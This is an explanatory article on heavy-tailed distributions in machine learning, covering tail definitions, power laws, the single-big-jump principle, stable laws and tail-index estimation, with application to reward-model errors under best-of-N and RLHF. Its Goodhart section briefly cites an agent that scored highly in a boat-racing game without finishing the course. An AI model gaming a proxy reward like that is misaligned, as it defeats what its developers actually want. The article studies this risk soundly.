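# Heavy-tailed distributions in machine learning

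## What heavy tails are

A probability distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values, though rare, are common enough to dominate sums, averages and maxima. Wealth, city sizes and computer file sizes are heavy-tailed, and one case can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Human height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, list communications networks, financial risk and the spread of epidemics among the systems that require such distributions. In machine learning, the scores that training pushes upwards, the errors in those scores, and the gradients used in training may all be heavy-tailed. The Caltech computer scientist Adam Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, complains that much of the field still designs its algorithms with intuitions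 that hold only for light tails.

### The tail function and the exponential test

Take any random quantity Y. Its tail function gives, for each level x, the probability that Y exceeds x:

F̄(x) = P(Y > x)

Every tail function F̄(x) falls to zero as x grows, and whether a tail is heavy depends only on how fast it falls. Y is light-tailed if F̄(x) stays below some multiple of e^(−tx) for some t > 0, however small, and heavy-tailed if no such t exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on errors in learned rewards, defines a heavy tail as one for which e^(tx) · F̄(x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0. Foss et al. instead require the mean of e^(tY) to be infinite for every t > 0. The two definitions differ only for tails that fall in irregular steps.

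The Gaussian is clearly light-tailed, because its tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The exponential distribution is also light-tailed and marks the border between light and heavy tails. Tails such as e^(−√x), a member of the Weibull family, are just on the heavy side of that border. At x = 100, this tail is still about 5 in 100,000, while e^(−x) is about 4 in 10^44.

The test covers the right tail (large positive values). To cover large negative values, one applies it to −Y. For a vector such as a gradient, one usually applies it to its length or to a single coordinate.

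Multiplying light-tailed random variables can produce a heavy-tailed one. For example, the product of two independent exponential variables, each with tail e^(−x), exceeds x whenever both variables exceed √x. This happens with probability e^(−2√x), which decays more slowly than any exponential in x, so the product is heavy-tailed. Foss and colleagues note that with independent Gaussian variables, it takes a product of three.

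### Subexponential tails, and a tangle of names

Theorems about sums usually need slightly more than a heavy tail. A non-negative quantity is subexponential if, for two independent draws Y₁ and Y₂,

P(Y₁ + Y₂ > x) / P(Y > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The limit is 2 because either of the two draws can exceed x on its own. For the exponential distribution, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because a high total usually comes from both draws together. Foss and colleagues show that every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, and they describe the heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential as "distinctly pathological", so the two classes are nearly the same for applied purposes.

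The same word has an almost opposite meaning in the branch of probability that machine-learning theory uses most. Roch and Johnson (2021), in *Lecture 8* of a course on high-dimensional probability, introduce sub-exponential variables as those whose tails decay slightly more slowly than sub-gaussian ones (a sub-gaussian tail is bounded by some Gaussian tail). A sub-exponential tail in this sense is bounded by an exponential, so it is light. The exponential distribution is sub-exponential in this sense but not in the heavy-tailed sense, and no distribution on the positive numbers is both. The hyphen does not reliably distinguish the two senses, since *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions*, a machine-learning paper, omits it and still uses the light-tailed sense. A convergence theorem that assumes "subexponential noise" therefore most likely excludes heavy tails. From here on, the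 word always has the heavy-tailed sense.

Other labels are also used inconsistently. Some writers treat "fat-tailed" as a synonym of heavy-tailed, while others reserve it for power laws. "Long-tailed" technically means that F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every fixed y, so a quantity that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by any fixed margin as well. Many authors, however, use the term for any heavy-tailed distribution. Some authors require infinite variance for "heavy-tailed", which would exclude the Weibull example above, so two papers can agree on every measurement of a quantity and still disagree about whether it is heavy-tailed.

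### Power laws and the tail index

The heaviest tails in common use are power laws, where F̄(x) falls like x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, whose tail is exactly x^(−α) from x = 1 upwards. With α = 1.5, exceeding 100 is about 32 times less likely than exceeding 10, and the same ratio holds between 10,000 and 100,000. With an exponential tail, each further tenfold increase in x reduces the probability by a much larger factor than the last.

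The tail index also settles which moments exist. The moment of order k is the mean of Y^k. For a Pareto quantity the density falls like x^(−α−1), so computing the moment means adding up x^(k−α−1) over all large x, and that total is finite only when k is smaller than α. It follows that:

- for α ≤ 1 even the mean is infinite;
- for 1 < α ≤ 2 the mean is finite and the variance infinite;
- for 2 < α ≤ 4 the variance is finite, and the fourth moment, on which the usual measure of "peakedness" (kurtosis) depends, is infinite.

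For other power-law tails, the kth moment can be finite or infinite in the borderline case k = α. Any actual sample has a finite variance, but when the distribution's variance is infinite, the sample variance jumps whenever a new record-sized value arrives and never settles down as data accumulate.

A heavy-tailed distribution can have finite variance. For example, all moments of the Weibull distribution are finite, even for the shapes that make it heavy-tailed. This matters because some results about optimisation and estimation depend on the exponential test, while others depend on whether the second moment exists.

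### The principle of one big jump

In his lecture, Wierman imagines that 50 students report their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet, probably because many of the students are a little over six feet tall. The followers add up to 1,025,000, probably because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern a conspiracy and the second a catastrophe. Probability theorists call the second the principle of a single big jump.

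The formal statement, in the version of Foss and colleagues, is that for n independent subexponential draws

P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > x) ≈ P(max(Y₁, …, Yₙ) > x)

with the ratio of the two sides tending to 1 as x grows. Since a sum of non-negative terms is always at least as large as its largest term, the only significant way for the sum to pass a very high level is for one term to pass it alone.

The Weibull tail e^(−x^s), which is heavy for s < 1 and light otherwise, shows why a large sum of heavy-tailed draws tends to come from one large draw. Suppose two draws add up to 25. If s = 1/2, the exponential factor is e^(−√25) = e^(−5) for one draw supplying the whole total and e^(−2√12.5), or about e^(−7.1), for an even split, which is about eight times smaller. The lopsided split is therefore more likely, and its advantage grows with the total. If s = 2, the even split is far more likely, with a factor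 of e^(−312.5) against e^(−625) for the lopsided one. Foss and colleagues plot the distribution of the first draw's share of the total. It piles up near 0 and 1 for s = 1/2, is flat for s = 1 (the exponential case), and gathers around one half for s = 2.

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) checks the principle numerically for power laws by comparing simulated sums with both their largest terms and the theoretical estimate.

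The principle applies to unusually large sums, but readers tend to extend it to ordinary ones. A thousand Pareto draws with α = 1.5 and a mean of 3 typically total around 3,000, and the largest is typically around 100, a few per cent of the whole. If the total is instead 5,000, the most likely explanation is that a single draw of about 2,000 supplied the excess.

Independence also matters. If two terms are always equal, both contribute equally to a large sum. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) investigates how much dependence the principle allows, and includes an intermediate case in which a single jump accounts for only a fraction of the large sums. One dominant term is evidence of a heavy tail but doesn't establish one. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) proves that one term can also dominate for some distributions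 outside the heavy-tailed class.

### How the largest of n draws grows

Much of machine learning consists of generating many candidates and keeping the best, so the behaviour of the maximum matters at least as much as that of the sum. The chance that at least one of n independent draws exceeds a high level x is close to n · F̄(x). A natural typical size for the maximum is the level where n · F̄(x) = 1, which one draw in n exceeds on average. The mean of the maximum is somewhat higher, because the maximum is sometimes far above this level.

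| Distribution | Growth of the maximum | Typical size, n = 1,000 | Typical size, n = 1,000,000 | Mean, n = 1,000 | Mean, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | roughly √(2 log n) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | log n | 6.9 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Weibull, tail e^(−√x) | (log n)² | 48 | 191 | 58 | 209 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | n^(1/α) | 100 | 10,000 | about 268 | about 26,800 |

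Here log is the natural logarithm. Going from a thousand draws to a million adds less than 2 to the Gaussian maximum and about 7 to the exponential one, but multiplies the Pareto maximum by 100. The Weibull maximum grows about fourfold over the same range, so the maximum of a heavy-tailed distribution with finite moments can grow much more like the exponential's than the Pareto's.

### Rewards, errors and gradients

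A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, such as the answers a language model might give to a prompt. The base policy is the one training starts from. A reward model is a model trained to score outputs as a proxy for human judgement or correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the preferences of human annotators and then train the policy to earn high scores from it. Best-of-N is simpler and doesn't change the policy. It draws N outputs, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. That score is the maximum of N draws, so how fast it grows with N depends on the tail of the score distribution, as in the table.

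The usual measure of how far a new policy π has moved from a base policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken under the new policy. If the base policy gives some answer one time in a thousand and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward during training, so that the policy pays for straying.

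The need for such a brake comes from the gap between the score and what the developers want. Write V for the true value of an output, U for the measured score, or proxy, and X for the error:

U = V + X

The score U can always be written as V + X, because X is defined as U − V. The substantive assumptions are about X, mainly how heavy its tail is and whether it is independent of V. Some of Kwa and colleagues' theorems require independence, which they acknowledge seems not to hold in practice. The tail of X also depends on the policy that produces the outputs, so a claim that a reward model has light-tailed error is incomplete unless it specifies that policy.

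Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. Kwa and colleagues cite an agent that learned to score highly in a boat-racing video game without finishing the course. The single-big-jump principle suggests why tails matter here. If U = X + V, where X is subexponential and V has a much lighter tail, then an extremely high U is almost always due to a large X, which affects the V of whatever one selects for high U.

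Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient of a loss, which is estimated on a small batch of data to save computation. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data. If this noise is heavy-tailed, an occasional batch can move the parameters further than many ordinary steps combined.

### Quantities on a computer are bounded

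Strictly speaking, nothing inside a computer is heavy-tailed, because its numbers are bounded. The largest finite value of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, and any bounded quantity trivially passes the exponential test and has all its moments. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, and hence finitely many possible rewards. They therefore call a quantity effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Any claim that a reward, an error or a gradient is heavy-tailed has to be read in this sense.

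The looser sense of "infinite variance" keeps most of the strict sense's practical meaning. If we discard everything above 10,000 from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and minimum value 1, the mean square becomes finite, at about 297. Raising the ceiling to 1,000,000 increases it to about 2,997, even though only one draw in a million exceeds the old ceiling. The variance is finite in both cases, but it depends on the ceiling and hardly at all on the bulk of the data, which is what "infinite variance" means in practice.

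The bound has a noticeable effect only when there are enough draws to reach it. If the bound is a billion, the largest of a million draws would typically be about 10,000, and the sample would look no different from one drawn without a bound. If the bound is 50, a thousand draws would already reach it, and the power law would predict the maximum poorly for samples of that size or larger.

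## Choosing between the Student t, lognormal and Lévy stable distributions

The usual distributions for modelling a heavy-tailed quantity are the Student t, the lognormal and the Lévy stable family. Each arises from a simple process, so knowing how an error or a gradient is produced gives some grounds for choosing between them before looking at data. The families also differ in their moments. A t distribution can have any tail index, a lognormal has finite moments of every order, and every stable distribution except the Gaussian has infinite variance.

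### The Student t

The Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom (ν can be any positive number) has the density

f(x) = c · (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), with c = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(νπ) · Γ(ν/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Near zero the curve resembles a Gaussian bell. Far out, the 1 in the bracket stops mattering and the density falls like x^(−ν−1), so the tail function is

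F̄(x) ≈ c · ν^((ν−1)/2) · x^(−ν)

The tail index of the Student t distribution is its degrees of freedom, ν. For ν = 3, the probability of exceeding a large x is about 1.10/x³. Moments exist only for orders below ν, so the mean requires ν > 1 and the variance requires ν > 2, where it equals ν/(ν−2). At ν = 1 the t is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, and as ν grows it approaches the Gaussian.

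The Student t distribution arises from Gaussian noise whose variance is random. If Z is a standard Gaussian and W is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom (for whole ν, the sum of ν squared independent standard Gaussians), then Y = Z/√(W/ν) has the t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Given W, Y is Gaussian with variance ν/W, so its extreme values come mostly from draws in which W is close to zero. For small w, the probability that W falls below w is approximately proportional to w^(ν/2). A positive Y exceeds x when W falls below νZ²/x², so for large x the probability that Y exceeds x is approximately proportional to x^(−ν).

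Whether a Gaussian with uncertain variance has a heavy tail depends on the distribution of the variance. If the variance is bounded, the tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian whose variance equals the bound. If the variance follows an exponential distribution, the result is the Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential and therefore light. The Student t has a power-law tail because its variance, ν/W, has a power-law tail with index ν/2.

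The process also assumes that each draw gets a new variance. If several draws share one variance, as the errors on all answers to a difficult prompt might, their extreme values occur together, and the single-big-jump principle no longer describes their sum.

### The lognormal

A positive quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is Gaussian. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density is

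f(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) · exp(−(log x − μ)²/(2σ²))

With z = (log x − μ)/σ, the tail function is the Gaussian tail at z:

F̄(x) = P(Z > z) ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)) for large z

The lognormal distribution's moment of order k is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2), which is finite for every k. The distribution is still heavy-tailed because its tail decays roughly as exp(−(log x)²/(2σ²)), which is slower than any exponential since (log x)² grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x.

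Over a limited range, a lognormal tail looks like a power law. Its local index, the steepness of the tail on log-log axes, rises slowly with x. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, it is about 2.6 at x = 10, 4.8 at x = 100 and 7.0 at x = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in x adds roughly 2.3/σ² to the index, which is only about 0.25 when σ = 3. The curvature would then be hard to detect in data spanning a factor of a hundred.

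A lognormal distribution can arise from multiplying many independent positive factors. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. If those logarithms have finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately Gaussian, and the product is then approximately lognormal. Nair, Wierman and Zwart call this the multiplicative central limit theorem in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. The standard example is a quantity that grows by a random percentage at each of many steps.

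### The Weibull with exponent below 1

The central limit theorem describes the bulk of such a product, and its far tail can look different. Suppose there are m independent factors, each with a tail like e^(−x^r). The likeliest way for the product to exceed a very high x is for every factor to reach about x^(1/m), which has a probability of roughly

exp(−m · x^(r/m))

This is a Weibull tail with exponent s = r/m. Two exponential factors (m = 2, r = 1) give s = 1/2, and three Gaussian factors (m = 3, r = 2) give s = 2/3, consistent with the earlier examples. The same product can therefore be close to lognormal in its bulk and Weibull in its far tail.

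In full, the Weibull distribution with scale x₀ has

F̄(x) = exp(−(x/x₀)^s) and f(x) = (s/x₀) · (x/x₀)^(s−1) · exp(−(x/x₀)^s)

The Weibull's moment of order k is x₀^k · Γ(1 + k/s), which is again finite for every k. For s < 1, its tail is heavier than every exponential but eventually lighter than every lognormal, which is in turn eventually lighter than every power law. Physicists call this case the stretched exponential. In *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, Laherrere and Sornette matched a Weibull, a lognormal and a shifted power law over the middle of a ranked data set. They found the same order in the extremes, where the Weibull had the thinnest tail, followed by the lognormal and then the power law.

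Laherrere and Sornette also fitted Weibull tails to US offshore oil fields (s = 0.35) and the radio emissions of galaxies (s = 0.11). They interpret the second value as the result of a cascade of about 10 multiplications if the individual factors are exponential, or about 20 if they are Gaussian. But the good fit doesn't establish that any multiplication took place, since other mechanisms can produce similar curves.

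In proofs, the Weibull tail often serves as an upper bound. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, call a quantity sub-Weibull if, for some K,

P(|Y| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−(x/K)^s)

For s < 1, the expected maximum of n sub-Weibull variables with tail exponent s grows no faster than (log n)^(1/s), a rate that independent Weibull draws attain. No lognormal or t distribution is sub-Weibull for any s > 0, so a guarantee for sub-Weibull rewards doesn't cover them.

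### The stable family

A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The Gaussian has this property, since a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian. Most other stable distributions have no closed formula for the density, so authors define them through the characteristic function φ(u), the mean of e^(iuY). It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent terms it is the product of the terms' characteristic functions. Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations*, give the stable family as

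φ(u) = exp( iδu − |γu|^α · (1 − iβ · sgn(u) · tan(πα/2)) )

for α ≠ 1, with a logarithmic term in place of the tangent at α = 1. Here δ sets the location, γ > 0 the width and β, between −1 and 1, the asymmetry. The exponent α lies between 0 and 2. Other parameterisations exist, and Nolan (2017), in *Stable Distributions*, devotes a section to them, so it is worth checking which one a paper or program uses.

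At α = 2 the formula gives a Gaussian with variance 2γ². For α < 2 the tail is a power law with index α:

F̄(x) ≈ (1 + β) · γ^α · Γ(α) · sin(πα/2)/π · x^(−α)

except at β = −1, where the right tail is lighter. Only moments of order below α exist. The variance is therefore infinite for every α < 2, and the mean exists, and equals δ, only for α > 1.

The tail coefficient of a stable distribution shrinks as α approaches 2. For a symmetric distribution with γ = 1, it is 0.32 at α = 1, 0.048 at α = 1.9 and zero at α = 2. A stable distribution with α close to 2 therefore nearly coincides with a Gaussian up to some crossover point, as *Nonextensive statistical mechanics and central limit theorems I* (2007) illustrates. The power law is visible only in the rarer values beyond that point.

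Three stable distributions have well-known closed-form densities. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) lists them as the Gaussian (α = 2), the Cauchy (α = 1) and the Lévy (α = 1/2). The last name causes confusion. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008) uses "Lévy distribution" for any member of the stable family, while Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, uses it for the single member with α = 1/2 and β = 1, whose density is

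f(x) = √(C/(2π)) · x^(−3/2) · e^(−C/(2x)) for x > 0

The one-sided Lévy distribution takes only positive values and has an infinite mean. It is different from symmetric "Lévy noise" with α = 1.8, which takes both positive and negative values and has a finite mean. In the Python library SciPy, `levy` is the one-sided distribution and `levy_stable` is the Lévy stable family.

### The generalised central limit theorem

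Stable distributions matter because they are the only possible limits for rescaled sums of independent draws from one distribution. The ordinary central limit theorem covers the case of finite variance. The generalised theorem covers power-law tails with infinite variance. Suppose that, as x grows,

x^α · P(Y > x) → c₊ and x^α · P(Y < −x) → c₋

with 0 < α < 2 and at least one of the constants positive. Then the sum of n draws, after a suitable shift and division by n^(1/α), converges to a stable distribution with index α. Its asymmetry is β = (c₊ − c₋)/(c₊ + c₋).

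The symmetric case shows where the n^(1/α) comes from. Amir derives that a power-law tail with index α < 2 makes the characteristic function behave like 1 − C|u|^α near u = 0. The characteristic function of the sum divided by n^(1/α) is then

φ(u/n^(1/α))^n ≈ (1 − C|u|^α/n)^n → e^(−C|u|^α)

which is the characteristic function of a symmetric stable distribution. If the variance is finite, the leading term is proportional to u² instead, and the same steps with √n in place of n^(1/α) lead to a Gaussian. The constant C depends only on the tails. As Amir points out, this remains true even if the power law begins only at very large values, although the sum then needs more terms before the limit describes it well.

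The rate for averages follows directly. For α between 1 and 2 the mean M of Y exists, and for large n the theorem gives

Y₁ + … + Yₙ ≈ nM + n^(1/α) · L

where L is a stable random variable whose distribution doesn't depend on n. Dividing by n gives

average − M ≈ n^(1/α − 1) · L = n^(−(1 − 1/α)) · L

So the typical error of the average, measured by a quantity such as the median absolute error, shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/α)). The mean squared error is not usable here because it is infinite for every n.

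When the variance is finite, the error of an average of n draws shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many draws. At α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as many draws. At α = 1.1 the exponent is −1/11, and it takes 2,048 times as many. Amir shows that the sum of n Cauchy draws (α = 1) is a Cauchy variable n times as wide, so the average is exactly as spread out as a single draw. Below α = 1, the average becomes more spread out as n grows. If the tail probability falls exactly like x^(−2), as for a t with ν = 2, the error shrinks like √(log n / n), slightly more slowly than n^(−1/2). A t with ν = 3 has finite variance, so its averages converge at the n^(−1/2) rate.

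Tail indices between 1 and 2 are common in applied work. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) puts the exponent of a typical empirical power law between 2 and 3. This is the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index, so the range corresponds to finite means and infinite variances.

Wan and Zhang observed the slow rate in simulations of interacting electrons. They ran one simulation 50 times and estimated the energy in each run from 500,000 samples. The sampled energies had a long left tail with a fitted index of 1.51 ± 0.04. They then averaged the samples in bins of different sizes n and rescaled the averages by n^(1 − 1/α). The rescaled averages from all bin sizes followed the same stable distribution, with a fitted index of 1.50 ± 0.02. Both fits use the same data, but the first is based on the extremes of single samples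 and the second on the spread of averages, so their agreement is a good check on the theorem.

The usual confidence interval, two standard errors on either side of the average, should have missed the true energy in two or three of the 50 runs, but it missed in six. Wan and Zhang prove that the computed standard error shrinks at the same rate as the true error, which helps explain why such results can look well behaved. The factor of two is wrong, however, so they used simulated stable draws to replace it with factors of 3.90 below the average and 1.22 above it. The corrected interval missed in two runs.

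### Exceedance probabilities

The table gives the chance of exceeding the mean by 3, 5, 10 and 100 standard deviations. The Cauchy has no mean or standard deviation, so its row measures distance from the centre in units of γ, the distance within which half its draws fall.

| Distribution | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0013 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 7.6 × 10^−24 | about 10^−2174 |
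| Weibull, s = 1/2 | 0.020 | 0.0072 | 0.0011 | 6.2 × 10^−10 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.0058 | 0.00083 | 3.7 × 10^−8 |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 0.0069 | 0.0016 | 0.00021 | 2.1 × 10^−7 |
| Cauchy (units of γ) | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |

The lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has mean 1.65 and standard deviation 2.16, so ten standard deviations above the mean is x = 23.3. The lognormal exceeds this value with probability 0.00083, the same probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds ln 23.3 = 3.15. The Student t with ν = 3 has standard deviation √3, so its approximate tail of 1.10/x³ becomes 0.21/k³ at k standard deviations. This approximation already agrees with the exact value at k = 10.

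The lognormal is about four times as likely as the t to exceed 10 standard deviations, but the t is nearly six times as likely to exceed 100. The two are equally likely to exceed about 43 standard deviations, with a probability of roughly 2.7 in a million. Of the four distributions, the Weibull is the most likely to exceed 10, but it is the least likely of the three heavy-tailed ones to exceed 100. The Weibull and lognormal have higher probabilities at the lower thresholds partly because they cannot go below zero, so their large deviations are all on the right. Counting both tails of the t would double its probabilities but would not change the ranking at 3, 5 or 10 standard deviations.

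The relevant part of the table depends on the number of draws. With a thousand draws, the typical largest value (the level one draw in a thousand exceeds) is 5.9 standard deviations above the mean for the t, 9.4 for the lognormal and 10.2 for the Weibull. With a million draws, the order reverses and the figures are 60, 53 and 42. So the t, which has the heaviest tail asymptotically, can still produce the smallest extremes of the three with a thousand draws.

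The comparison also depends on the parameters. Raising the lognormal's σ from 1 to 2 increases its probability of exceeding 100 standard deviations to 8.6 × 10^−6, about 40 times that of the t. The t's probability still becomes the larger one, but much further out.

### What speaks for each family

The Student t suits errors that can be positive or negative and whose typical size varies from case to case. A reward model that is precise on familiar prompts and erratic on unfamiliar ones would have such errors, although the t also requires the distribution of the error variance across prompts to have a power-law tail. The t is easy to fit because its density is explicit, and unlike the lognormal and stable distributions, it can represent a power law with finite variance. It is less suitable when errors in one direction are much more extreme than in the other, because it is symmetric.

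A lognormal makes more sense for a positive quantity that is the product of many factors. The length of a gradient may be an example, because backpropagation multiplies one term per layer, though these terms are matrices and hardly independent. Outside machine learning, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude, as probably lognormal. A lognormal has finite variance, but its sample mean can still converge slowly. With σ = 3, the standard deviation is 90 times the mean, so it takes about 810,000 draws to reduce the standard error of the sample mean to a tenth of the true mean.

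Stable distributions have the strongest theorem behind them, but it applies under narrow conditions. A sum of many independent terms with infinite variance should be close to stable. This is the argument for stable models of gradient noise, since a batch gradient is an average over examples. The argument fails if per-example gradients have finite variance. If their tail index is 3, for instance, their average is nearly Gaussian in its bulk, but its far tail keeps the index 3 by the single-big-jump principle. No stable distribution has both properties. Even when the variance is infinite, the average over a small batch may be far from stable.

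The Weibull with s < 1 has the lightest tail of these models. It suits a product of a few light-tailed factors, or data with large extremes but a tail clearly thinner than a power law. If neither the process nor the data is enough to choose a family, it is safer to repeat a calculation with both a lognormal and a t fitted to the same observations, because their tail probabilities can agree closely over the observed range and still differ by orders of magnitude beyond it.

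## Testing whether a quantity is heavy-tailed

A heavy tail is defined by how a distribution behaves as x goes to infinity, but every sample has a largest value, so a test can only show how the tail behaves over the range the data cover. Analysts usually start with plots, which assume little about the distribution, then move on to estimates and model comparisons, which assume more.

### Plotting the tail function

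The fraction of observations at or above a value estimates F̄ at that value, so the estimate is 1/n at the largest of n observations, 2/n at the second largest, and so on. On a plot of log F̄ against x, an exponential tail is a straight line, a Gaussian tail bends downwards, and a heavy tail gets flatter as x grows. On a plot of log F̄ against log x, a power law is a straight line with slope −α, while lognormal and Weibull tails bend downwards.

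The second plot is more popular than the first and easier to misread, because a power law gives a straight line on log-log axes but other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight.

Fitting the line to a histogram estimates the tail index less accurately than fitting it to the tail function. With 10,000 draws from a power law whose tail index was 1.5, Clauset and colleagues got an index of 0.39 from a histogram with equal-width bins and 0.19 from one with widening bins. Lines fitted to the tail function gave 1.48 and 1.49.

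### Comparing quantiles

A quantile plot compares data with a reference distribution. It plots the j-th smallest of n values on the vertical axis against the reference quantile at probability j/(n + 1) on the horizontal axis. If the data follow the reference distribution up to a shift and rescaling, the points lie close to a straight line. If the data have a heavier right tail, the rightmost points rise above that line.

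Plotting data against a Gaussian reference shows whether the tail is heavier than Gaussian, but exponential data would also pass that test. A heavy tail is defined as one heavier than exponential, so the exponential reference is the relevant one, and it is best applied only to the upper part of the data. Kwa and colleagues plot reward-model scores against both references, using only the upper half of the scores for the exponential plot. If the tail were heavy, the slope of that plot would keep increasing.

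The last few points are weak evidence because they vary widely between samples. The largest of n exponential draws, for example, has a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the distribution's mean, even when n is large. A sensible check is to simulate many samples from the fitted reference distribution, refit the distribution to each one, and see how far their points stray from the line.

### The mean excess

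The mean excess at a threshold v is the average amount by which values above v exceed it:

e(v) = E[Y − v | Y > v]

The mean excess e(v), the average amount by which values above v exceed v, is constant for an exponential distribution and falls as v increases for a Gaussian. For a Pareto distribution with α > 1, it is v/(α − 1), which is a rising straight line. For the Weibull tail e^(−√x), it is 2√v + 2, which rises but gradually flattens. A rising plot of e(v) against v therefore suggests a heavy tail, and specifically a power law if the plot is straight.

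For α ≤ 1 the true mean excess is infinite, although the plot still shows a finite curve. For α between 1 and 2 it is finite, but the sample averages converge slowly. The right-hand end of the plot is unreliable because each point there averages only a few values.

### The Hill estimator

Suppose the tail above a threshold u is exactly Pareto, so that a value above u exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−α). Then log(Y/u) exceeds t with probability e^(−αt). It is an exponential variable with mean 1/α, and the natural estimate of α is one over the average log. For the k values above u,

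α̂ = k / [log(Y₁/u) + … + log(Y_k/u)]

If the values above a threshold of 10 are 40, 22, 16, 13 and 11, their ratios to the threshold are 4, 2.2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.386, 0.788, 0.470, 0.262 and 0.095, which add up to about 3.00, so the estimated tail index α̂ is 5/3.00, or about 1.7. Without the value 40, the sum is 1.616 and the estimate is 4/1.616, or about 2.5. Removing this one observation makes the variance look finite instead of infinite, because the estimate rises above 2.

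This doesn't justify leaving out the largest value, because removing it always raises the estimate. The value also isn't surprising, since the largest of five draws from a Pareto tail with α = 1.67 is typically around 40. The main problem is that five values are too few to determine whether the mean is finite, let alone the variance. The standard error of α̂ is roughly α̂/√k, here about 0.7, and the exact 95% interval under the Pareto assumption runs from 0.54 to 3.4. For an estimate of 1.7 to be two standard errors below 2, there must be about 130 values above the threshold.

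Papers report the result on different scales. The density exponent that Clauset and colleagues use would be 2.7 in this example. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) uses "tail index" for 1/α, which would be 0.6. A smaller value means a heavier tail on the first scale but a lighter one on the second.

In practice u is usually one of the observations, and a Hill plot shows the estimate for every k so that the reader can look for a flat stretch. The estimate is noisy when k is small. When k is large, it includes data from below the power-law region, which biases it. According to *Regression estimator for the tail index*, the estimator converges to the right value only if k grows with n while k/n shrinks to zero.

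Flat stretches of a Hill plot are hard to identify. Neighbouring estimates share nearly all their data, so they are close to each other even when they are wrong. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) compares the path of the plot to a modified Brownian motion, and *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) mentions the nickname "Hill Horror Plot". Plotting against log k spreads out the smallest values of k, and *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) cites a proof that an alternative version of the plot is more accurate when the tail isn't exactly Pareto.

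The Hill estimator returns a positive, finite α for any data, including Gaussian data, so it can't show that a power law exists. The estimate also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to the threshold and to all five values above raises the estimate from 1.7 to 2.7 without changing the shape of the tail. This is a problem for reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons, because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons the same.

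### Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution

Both limitations disappear with the generalised Pareto distribution. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately satisfy

P(Y − u > x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ > 0 is a scale and ξ a shape. If ξ > 0 the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). If ξ < 0 the distribution has a maximum, at u − σ/ξ. Maximum likelihood estimates both parameters without fixing the sign of ξ in advance, and adding a constant to the data and the threshold changes nothing.

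This generality makes the estimate of ξ less precise. In large samples its variance is about (1 + ξ)²/k, where k is the number of values above the threshold, compared with ξ²/k for the Hill estimator. At ξ = 0.5 (α = 2), a generalised Pareto fit needs nine times as large a k for the same accuracy.

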